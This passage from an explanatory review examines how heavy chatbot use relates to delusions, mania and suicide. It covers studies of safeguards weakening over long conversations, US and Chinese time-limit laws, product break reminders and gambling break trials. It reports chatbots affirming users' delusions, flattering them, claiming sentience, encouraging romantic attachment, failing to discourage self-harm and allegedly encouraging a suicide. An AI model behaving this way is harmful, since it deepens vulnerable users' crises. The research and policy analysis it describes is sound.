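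A patient's personality or interest in technology can't explain why use repeatedly rises and falls, since neither changes much from month to month. But the rise in use may still be a symptom of the illness, a cause of it, or both. Mania reduces the need for sleep, so a patient who sleeps three hours instead of eight has five extra hours a day to fill, often when nobody else is awake. If the patient spends those hours with a chatbot and stays up even later as a result, use that began as a symptom also makes the illness worse.

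The order of events would help show whether increased use triggered the relapse, if someone had recorded it. If use rose only after other symptoms appeared, the increase could not have triggered the relapse, though it might have prolonged it. If use rose first, the increase might have been a trigger or the earliest visible symptom. Monitoring use could be helpful in either case, because an increase can be a warning sign even if it doesn't cause the relapse.

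Kim and colleagues also found that psychiatrists tended to describe limited use as helpful and intense use as harmful. One patient used ChatGPT to organise their emotions, not for comfort, and improved. Another felt less isolated. Other patients spent most of the day talking to a chatbot or said it understood them better than their family did. This pattern resembles a J-shaped curve, but nobody measured hours of use. Psychiatrists may also be more likely to call use excessive when they know that the patient got worse.

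Chatbots may start some delusions and only shape others. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Chancellor argues that AI can trigger a decline but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. On that view, 300 hours of use could be dangerous for someone with those conditions and only tiring for someone without them.

### What happened when use stopped or changed

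The cases show that severe harm can accompany very heavy use, including in people with no recorded history of mental illness. Drug-safety investigators judge whether a drug caused a reaction partly by asking whether the patient recovered after stopping it and relapsed after restarting it. Neither Brooks's case nor Irwin's clearly passes this test.

Brooks stopped believing in his discovery while he was still using ChatGPT, after Gemini gave him a different answer. Hours of use alone therefore can't have been enough to sustain the delusion, and the content of the replies must have mattered. Irwin relapsed in June after apparently spending about a month away from ChatGPT, which could be a lasting effect of his earlier use or an illness following its own course. He went back into hospital on 25 July. According to his lawyers, when he returned to ChatGPT the next day, it used its saved memories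 to greet him as "you glorious maniac", so the greeting can't explain that admission.

Sleep loss is one mechanism worth testing, since both men were sleeping very little before the worst of their episodes. If it contributes to harm, an hour with a chatbot at three in the morning should be more harmful than an hour at lunchtime. Researchers could check this by comparing people with similar weekly hours of chatbot use but different bedtimes, and by recording sleep and symptoms daily to see which changes first.

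Dohnány and colleagues describe another possible mechanism, a feedback loop in which a chatbot and a vulnerable user reinforce each other's beliefs. In a small test of the chatbot's side of this loop, the Times reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation, and both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had been sceptical when Brooks described the whole idea in a new conversation. The excerpts contained fewer than 20 messages, so a chatbot may join in a delusion that is already under way without hundreds of hours of conversation.

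## Tests of how chatbots change over long conversations

A chatbot's hundredth reply can be a different exposure from its first, even if the user types the same words both times. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that the language model behind a chatbot receives the whole conversation at every turn and generates a likely continuation. If someone opens a new chat and asks "Am I onto something?", the model receives only that question. If the question follows 99 messages in which the chatbot praised the user's theory, more praise is a likely continuation. Affectionate replies can make further affection likely in the same way.

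This effect can now build up over much more text than it used to. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost access to early messages. Some newer models can process more than a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. It did not say after how many messages or hours this happens. Several research teams have since tried to measure the change.

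### The same messages after longer histories

Nicholls and colleagues used a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They tested five models with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it as context. Each model answered the same 12 messages, including one about stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3.

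GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's replies also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its scores did not change significantly. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies as the history grew.

The full history was roughly 22,000 words long, or about an hour and a half of reading. It also became more extreme as it went on, and by the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The models may therefore have been responding to the history's content rather than its length.

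In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm, and had models write new replies to the users' messages. They then repeated the test with earlier messages from the same conversation placed before the excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. At one message a minute, counting both sides, the all-night user could reach 350 messages in a single session of nearly six hours.

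For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about four percentage points and the rate of replies that encouraged a personal relationship by about six. These estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way earlier in the transcript. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

This is the best evidence so far that length itself matters, but the adjustment covers only the chatbot's earlier messages, not everything the user had written. The excerpts also differed between lengths, because excerpts from near the start of a conversation did not have 350 earlier messages to add.

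### Cold chatbots that became warmer

A chatbot's tone can drift even in conversations that don't involve delusions. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used a language model to help write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each. They ran each script on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once with the model told to be cold, once with it told to be sarcastic and once on its default settings. Another language model rated the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

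Over 100 turns, the cold chatbots' scores rose by 0.48 to 0.82 points for empathic language and by 0.32 to 0.82 points for seeming human. The chatbots were still much colder than the default versions at the end. The average gap between cold and default replies shrank by only 15–28% between the early and late parts of the conversations.

The common pattern was a return towards each model's default behaviour, not a general increase in warmth. The gap in warmth between the cold and default versions shrank by more than the cold versions' scores rose, which implies that the default versions became slightly less warm. The sarcastic versions became more polite, although Gemini changed very little.

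This drift still matters for dose because the steering trial linked warmer models to greater attachment. A person who asks for an impersonal assistant may get a warmer one, and so a more intense dose, in the second hour than in the first. The cold versions also drifted about twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

### Conversations that began cleanly

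A test of a chatbot's first reply can miss problems that appear soon afterwards. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up requirements for chatbots, such as not flattering users, not inventing human experiences and not offering themselves as replacements for human relationships. From a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they selected 229 in which the first reply met every requirement but a later one broke at least one. They had 16 models write their own replies at each turn.

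Grok-4.7 did best, but it broke a requirement in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of its replies to single opening messages in a separate test. That increase doesn't prove that its behaviour deteriorated, because each additional reply is another chance to fail. A chatbot with a constant 10% chance of failure per reply would fail at least once in 41% of five-reply conversations. The team had also chosen conversations that led ChatGPT to break a requirement.

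The conversations had only two to five turns, so they provide no evidence about very long sessions. But the results suggest that testing models only on opening messages can produce misleading rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th on the longer conversations.

### Accepting a false premise

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier replies might make later ones less safe. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns, each between one of six models and a user in growing distress. In each matched pair of conversations, the users were equally distressed, but one also had a delusion, for example that the chatbot was a god. In the last four turns, the user expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others.

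During those turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the user was also delusional. When the researchers asked the models to assess the user before replying, the models identified distress about equally often whether or not the user was delusional, so the drop was not simply a failure to detect distress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed a delusion and intervened more often when one was present.

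In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer interventions (r = −0.44). In conversations about distress alone, they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26). A chatbot can accept that someone's job is miserable and still suggest a doctor, but if it has accepted that the doctor is part of a conspiracy, that suggestion would contradict what it has already written.

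Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up "narrative debt" and present it as a hypothesis. The correlation could also arise if some models are more agreeable from the start, and so accept more premises and intervene less. A stronger test would vary how many times the same model had already agreed with the user, but keep the final message the same.

### Older and newer models

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages came from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and whose odd experiences gradually turned into psychotic ideas. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem.

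| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised using chatbots less or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 (both Flash and Pro) and Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

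*Selected models.*

Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21, but this may not be evidence of a threshold. Six models first changed between days 21 and 26, possibly in response to unmistakable messages at that point in the script. Each model also went through the script only once. An early change isn't always better, and Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 as premature.

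Newer models from the same company often did better. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations on ChatGPT's ordinary website. GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end, when the user was more likely to need them.

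Newer models have not always been safer. In the excerpts Moore and colleagues used, delusion-related behaviour rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 but were much riskier when Nicholls and colleagues tested them. None of these tests of delusional conversations includes a model released after spring 2026. Huang and colleagues tested models from September 2026, but only in short conversations.

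### Feedback between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's agreement

In most of the tests so far, the user's messages were fixed, but a real user also reacts to the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues compare this mutual influence to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. Someone mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the person becomes more confident. Their next message is more certain, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree. The person may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who might disagree.

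Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's paranoia by simulating 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a worker whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. Paranoia in the worker's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (β = 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted paranoia in the worker's next message (β = 0.37). Because a model played the worker, this is evidence about how GPT-4o-mini continues a paranoid dialogue, not about how people form beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their account speculative.

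Feedback of this kind could produce a sudden rise in harm without any fixed threshold in hours. Suppose a user's conviction starts at 1, becomes harmful at 50, and changes by the same multiplier m with every exchange:

conviction after the next exchange = m × conviction now

| Multiplier (m) | Exchanges needed to reach 50 | Time at 30 exchanges an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Never | Never |
| 1.02 | 198 | 6.6 hours |
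| 1.05 | 81 | 2.7 hours |
| 1.10 | 42 | 1.4 hours |

*All figures are illustrative.*

If each exchange multiplies conviction by 1.10, conviction takes 34 exchanges to pass 25 but only eight more to pass 50. An observer would see little change for an hour and then a crisis, even though the percentage growth per exchange had stayed the same. Real conviction can't grow forever, so the curve would eventually level off.

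The important threshold is a multiplier of 1, which a person could cross without using the chatbot more than usual. Lost sleep or a more agreeable model might raise the multiplier, and a sceptical friend might lower it. Allan Brooks's delusion ended after a second chatbot contradicted the first.

Breaks also matter. With a multiplier of 1.02, the all-night user would reach 50 after 6.6 hours. The evening user would never reach it if conviction halved between sessions, but would reach it on the eighth evening if conviction fell by only 10%.

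*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. This is consistent with feedback, but the logs can't show whether long conversations produced these messages or the messages kept people talking.

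Feedback probably doesn't affect everyone equally. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language rose over the conversation in one group of simulated users but stayed level or fell slightly in a comparison group.

### Simulated users and replayed transcripts

When a language model plays a distressed person, the simulation can measure the effect of 100 messages but not the effect of staying awake until six in the morning to write them. The model doesn't get tired, miss work or receive calls from family. It can also behave implausibly. In one conversation described by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user kept chatting with ChatGPT while reporting that it was riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital.

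Tests that replay real transcripts don't need an invented user, but the conversation can't change course in response to the model being tested. If a newer model would have calmed someone down at message 10, the test still presents it with the delusion that had developed by message 300. This could make newer models look more dangerous than they are.

Replays could also make chatbots look safer than they are. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversation excerpts, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. Some of that gap is expected because the team chose harmful excerpts, but the original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay left out.

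Most of these tests reach the model through an API, a connection for software, rather than the website or app that people normally use. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5's behaviour through the same API also changed from mostly harmful to mostly helpful between August and October 2025. Differences between versions of a product can therefore be larger than the effect of conversation length.

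All these tests score the chatbot's replies or a simulated user's messages. They can show that an exposure becomes stronger or weaker, but not how many people it harms.

### One long session and memory across sessions

A session ends when someone stops typing for long enough, but the conversation sent to the model may continue across sessions. Suppose the evening user exchanges 60 messages a night. If they reopen the same chat each time, the history passes 350 messages on the sixth evening, although no session has lasted more than an hour. If they start a new chat each night without memory, the model receives only that night's messages.

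With memory features, a chatbot may keep a user's name, beliefs and past disclosures without receiving the full text of earlier conversations. Nicholls and colleagues argue that this can maintain a consistent relationship over weeks or months. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they didn't test this because they used temporary chats to keep one test from influencing another. Moore and colleagues didn't test memory either.

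An experiment could ask a model the same question under three conditions: after a continuous chat of 350 messages, with only a short set of memories saved from that chat, and with no history. If the saved memories had nearly as much effect as the full chat, cumulative exposure could change a chatbot's behaviour even for someone who never has a long session. If only the full chat had an effect, the length of the current conversation would be the better measure of dose.

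## Time thresholds in laws and products

Eleven US states had passed laws on chatbots by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). All 11 require reminders every three hours for at least some users. Most of these rules depend on session length, so they treat someone who talks to a chatbot all night differently from someone who spreads the same hours over a week of evenings.

### Reminder laws in the United States and China

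The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a company that knows a user is a minor to show a reminder at least every three hours during a "continuing" interaction. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough to include any system that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. Bots used only for customer service or technical assistance are exempt. The word "knows" narrows the law much more, because a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may never see a reminder.

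New York's law covers users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice when an interaction begins and then at least every three hours. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to mention a break. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

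MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the reminder intervals in the other states. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them every three hours for minors only. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Oregon's and Washington's laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Comprehensive AI legislation was still stalled in Congress in June 2026.

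China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules target addiction and other psychological harms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They would require services to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and companion services to let people leave easily, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that companies would also have to build systems to assess users' emotions.

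Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The two-hour prompt comes from the draft, so it doesn't show what Chinese companies must do now.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Time threshold | What must happen | Enforcement |
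|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Users the company knows are minors | Every 3 hours | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Lawsuits by injured people |
| New York | In force | All users | At the start (at most once a day) and every 3 hours | Notice that the user is not talking to a human | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225 | Starts 1 January 2027 | All users | Every 3 hours for adults, every hour for minors | Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |
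| California SB 1119 | Signed, with limits from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s, and everyone on services that don't determine age | 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | Chat stops, unless a parent has changed the setting | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by harmed children |
| China's draft measures | Replaced by final measures, in force since 15 July 2026 | Users of human-like AI services | After 2 hours | Prompt to take a break | Existing system of algorithm filing |

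The laws differ in their penalties as well as their intervals. According to Mondaq, injured users in Washington can sue for their actual losses, which a court may increase up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the state sets no statutory damages, so users can't claim a fixed sum for each missed reminder.

### California's move from reminders to limits

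On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can use companion chatbots. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

From 1 July 2027, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) will by default limit anyone under 18 to one hour in "a single continuous usage session" and two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these limits. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

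SB 1119 also addresses users who lie about their age. A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the phone or computer, or apply the child protections to everyone. If a company chose the second option, adults would have the same two-hour limit as children until the company knew they were adults.

The wording of the session limit seems to have improved during drafting. The Assembly committee described the June version as limiting time on "a single conversation", which a child might have avoided by opening a new chat. The final version refers to a session instead. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots a company controls, so switching between characters in one app doesn't reset it, but switching to another company's app does.

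Other provisions of the law address frequency and accumulated history, which a session limit can't. Companies must turn off push notifications for minors by default and take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return often. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default. For users aged 16 and 17, a company can turn memory on if it has guardrails to keep its safety measures from degrading. The law gives limits on "multiturn conversations" as one example. But these users may still reopen a saved chat. A 16-year-old who continued the same chat for an hour every evening could accumulate hundreds of messages without exceeding either time limit.

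Companies may not have to give minors in California any timed reminders in the first half of 2027, unless another law requires them. SB 1119 deletes the three-hour reminder from SB 243, and the deletion has no delayed start date. Most Californian laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the bill's new limits begin. From July, companies must provide "usage reminders" and, during long interactions, repeat the notice that the chatbot is AI, but the law doesn't specify an interval for either.

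### Time controls in products

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders during long sessions" in ChatGPT. OpenAI's description doesn't specify how many minutes or messages trigger a reminder, and it says the company would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, the reminder is a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break, and users must click or tap through it to continue.

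If a company doesn't publish its threshold, it can test different timings, and users can't learn to stop just short of it. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible, and research on dose is harder because two people with equally long sessions may have received different numbers of reminders.

Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers, added screen-time notifications and in October 2025 announced that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots. If its age checks work, the ban replaces a time threshold with no use at all for those users. Meta lets parents set daily time limits on teenagers' use of AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Assembly committee. The committee's summary of Google's measures for teenagers on Gemini mentions stricter content policies and lessons in responsible use, but no time limit.

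| Product | Time control | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Break reminder in long sessions | None |
| Character.AI | Screen-time notifications, then a ban on under-18s | Zero for under-18s |
| Meta's AI chatbots | Daily limits for teenagers, through parental controls | Depends on the parent's settings |

### Where the one-, two- and three-hour figures came from

California's three-hour interval dates to at least March 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a version of the bill that required notices for users of all ages at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The committee presented the notices as a response to concerns such as addiction, isolation and suicide, but gave no reason for choosing three hours.

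An earlier New York State Senate bill used almost the same words, "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". This suggests that one state borrowed from the other or that both used a common template. If so, their agreement isn't independent evidence for the three-hour figure. The nine later laws may also have followed these two.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York assemblymember Alex Bores argues that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't, and that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. This is a reason to have reminders, but it would justify an interval of 30 minutes as well as one of three hours.

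The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) records that a supporter of stricter rules cited the MIT–OpenAI trial when California revisited the subject in January 2026. The trial can't support a three-hour threshold, because even its heaviest participant averaged less than half an hour a day.

The limits in SB 1119 have no clearer basis. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists time limits among the default settings without justifying them, and the Assembly committee's analysis gives the one- and two-hour figures without citing evidence. The Assembly committee says the bill builds on a ballot measure proposed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The limits may have come from that measure, but the committee's summary of it doesn't mention them. The two-hour figure in China's draft isn't based on any known study either.

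None of these figures has a published empirical basis. Legislators probably agreed on round numbers that seemed reasonable. They had little better evidence to use, since existing surveys rarely ask about sessions this long. Buck and Maheux, for example, put all typical sessions longer than 30 minutes in one category, so their data can't show whether one hour is a better threshold than three.

The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for a limit than for a reminder. Legislators who chose a three-hour interval for reminders weren't claiming that two hours and 50 minutes is safe. An unnecessary reminder takes a few seconds of the user's time, but a limit set too low could cut off a teenager who is getting useful help.

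### The clocks applied to two seven-hour users

Suppose the all-night user talks from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. without a break, and both users are the right age for each rule to apply.

| Rule | Evening user | All-night user |
|---|---|---|
| California's current reminder | Never | 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. |
| New York's notice | At the start of each evening, so 7 a week | 11 p.m., 2 a.m. and 5 a.m., so 3 a week |
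| China's draft prompt, if it repeats | Never | 1, 3 and 5 a.m. |
| Washington's hourly reminder for minors | At most one, as each session ends | Every hour from midnight |
| California's limits from July 2027 | Full hour allowed every evening | Stopped at midnight, with up to 2 more hours possible afterwards |

New York's rule gives the evening user more than twice as many notices as the all-night user. The number of opening notices depends on how often someone starts a session, up to one notice a day, while the number of later notices depends on session length. The other reminder rules depend only on session length, so they give the evening user almost no reminders.

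California's new limits would cut the all-night user's total from seven hours to either two or about three, depending on how the company counts a day. The session limit would end the conversation at midnight. If the daily count also restarts at midnight, the user could take a short break and then talk for two more hours, for a total of about three. If the count covers any 24-hour period, the total would be two hours. The law doesn't define a day for this purpose, so a company could arguably choose either method.

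SB 243 and SB 1119 also don't specify how long a break must be before a new session begins. Suppose the all-night user splits the seven hours into three stretches of 2 hours 20 minutes, separated by 45-minute breaks. If the clock resets after 30 minutes of inactivity, a three-hour reminder never appears. If it resets only after 60 minutes, the whole night counts as one session of eight and a half hours, and the user gets two reminders.

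Frequent short use exposes the same weakness. Someone who starts a ten-minute chat every 48 minutes over 16 waking hours has 20 chats, which total 3 hours 20 minutes. If the clock resets after a 30-minute break, they would never see a three-hour reminder. If it resets only after a 60-minute break and counts the time between chats, they would see five reminders. A daily total avoids this problem, and California's daily limit would stop a minor after the twelfth chat.

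Even a daily total misses some patterns. Two hours a day adds up to 730 hours a year, twice the evening user's total, and someone who uses three companies' chatbots could reach three times that. None of these clocks would be triggered if a person's daily use rose from five minutes to an hour and 50 minutes within two weeks, although such a jump might be a better warning sign than the total. They also don't measure the time of day or the subject of the conversation.

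A session timer can also act too late. In one case on the Assembly committee's list, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 23-year-old's suicide during a four-hour conversation. A three-hour timer would have interrupted it once, an hour before it ended. State laws separately require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, however long they have been talking.

At the other extreme, Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days. A reminder every three hours would have appeared up to 100 times, or fewer if his pauses counted as breaks. His heavy use would easily have triggered the reminders, so their value would have depended on whether he took notice of them.

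## Whether reminders, limits and adaptive behaviour reduce harm

A break reminder can prevent harm only if people act on it, and no published trial appears to have tested whether chatbot users do. Usage caps and long enforced delays in chatbots also appear to be untested in published trials. ChatGPT's reminder, announced in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to end the conversation, and the announcement gives no figures on what people do next. By comparison, *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* counts 41 studies of pop-up messages in gambling published by 2020.

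Friction is anything that interrupts or slows use, such as reminders, caps and delays. An adaptive safeguard is a change in the system's own behaviour in response to a person's accumulated use or signs of distress.

### Notices that a chatbot is an AI

Most people know they are talking to an AI without a notice saying so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a randomised trial, 1,500 people discussed policy with a chatbot. One group saw a label saying that it was an AI, another saw a notice that it was trying to persuade them, and a third saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the third group said they had been talking to an AI. The notice about persuasion did make the chatbot less persuasive, so notices may work better when they contain something people don't already know.

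A label matters more when people could believe they are talking to a person. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies with 492 participants. In emotional conversations, an AI labelled as human created more closeness than real people did, but it lost this advantage when labelled as an AI. People who believed their partner was an AI also wrote shorter replies, according to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*. These findings support a notice at the start of a conversation, but they provide little evidence about repeating it to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year and knows what it is.

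Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human may hurt isolated users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies technology. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could therefore deepen the bond that legislators want to weaken, and could sadden someone whose only support is the chatbot. They worry most that a person might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

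These arguments don't come from trial results, and one message can't show that reminders cause suicides. The claim about confiding seems to conflict with the shorter replies in Kleinert's studies. Both could be right, because Kleinert's participants had signed up for an experiment, whereas people who seek out a companion chatbot may be those who find a machine easier to confide in. A trial could test this by randomly assigning companion users to a reminder about breaks, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, both or neither.

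For now, suggesting a break seems safer than reminding a lonely person that their AI companion isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when companies should pause these reminders. A law that requires a notice every three hours doesn't allow such pauses.

### Warnings, delays and advice to go to bed

Other chatbot studies have tested friction for different purposes. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants used their usual chatbots for a week, then for a second week with a browser extension that warned them about potentially concerning replies. The surveys measured trust in the chatbot and concern about AI risks, not dependence or time spent. Everyone received the warnings in the second week, so the study had no control group. The researchers also asked participants to rate at least 25 warnings, so participants had a reason to read warnings that ordinary users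 might dismiss.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared six designs meant to make people think more about a chatbot's answers. The team considered making users wait a long time for each reply but rejected the idea because it would only obstruct them, though they noted that such delays might suit a product meant to discourage use. The study therefore did not test the kind of friction most likely to reduce the time people spend with a chatbot.

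Anthropic's Claude offers an informal test of reminders written by the model itself. Fortune (2026) reports that hundreds of users have received messages from Claude urging them to rest, including one who was told to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight" and had evidently continued the conversation after the first two reminders. Some users found the messages thoughtful, and others were annoyed because Claude often got the time wrong.

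### Gambling pop-ups and enforced breaks

The closest tested equivalent of ChatGPT's reminder is a pop-up on a gambling website that appeared after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row, or about an hour of play. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two versions. The simple version gave the number of games played and asked whether the person wanted to continue. The longer version added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that a break often helps.

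Of 11,232 long sessions with the simple message, 75 (0.7%) ended immediately, compared with 169 of 11,878 (1.4%) with the longer message, or about one extra stop for every 130 long sessions. The operator replaced one message with the other instead of assigning them at random, so other changes could have contributed to the difference. The pop-up clearly had some effect, because sessions ended at exactly 1,000 games far more often than at 999 or 1,001. But most people who stopped also ignored the message in at least one other session.

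A randomised trial would need about 3,300 long sessions per group to detect a difference of this size, a number OpenAI could probably collect in a day.

Enforced breaks have a larger effect, at least on how long people stay away. Norsk Tipping already locked its online customers out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous gambling. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 21,129 customers to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. After a 15-minute break, people chose to stay away for disproportionately longer than after the shorter breaks, but the length of the break made no difference to how much they bet once they returned. Every group had a break, so the trial can't show whether a break is better than none.

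Breaks might also make people want to return. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Reported craving was highest after an eight-minute break, lower after a three-minute break and lowest with no break. Playing briefly without real money is not much like real gambling, but someone whose chatbot stops replying halfway through a painful confession might well think about little else until it returns.

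*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports the most striking result, from a longer break with a different trigger. A gambling company imposed a 60-minute break on British customers after they made ten deposits within 24 hours. The share who stopped gambling for the day because of the break rose from 0.1% to 45%. Timing may explain part of the increase, since an hour's break late in the evening can last until bedtime. The trigger may also matter, because repeatedly adding money is a better sign of trouble than time alone. An equivalent trigger for chatbots might be a user returning ten times in a day about the same worry.

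These studies help estimate how many people will stop when a chatbot prompts them to, but they are less useful for estimating harm. A gambler who stops can't lose any more money that day, while someone who closes a chatbot may lose useful help. Earlier spins of a slot machine also don't affect the next one, whereas a reopened chat keeps its history, so a break from a chatbot might work better if the person returned to a new chat.

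### Caps on deposits and playing time

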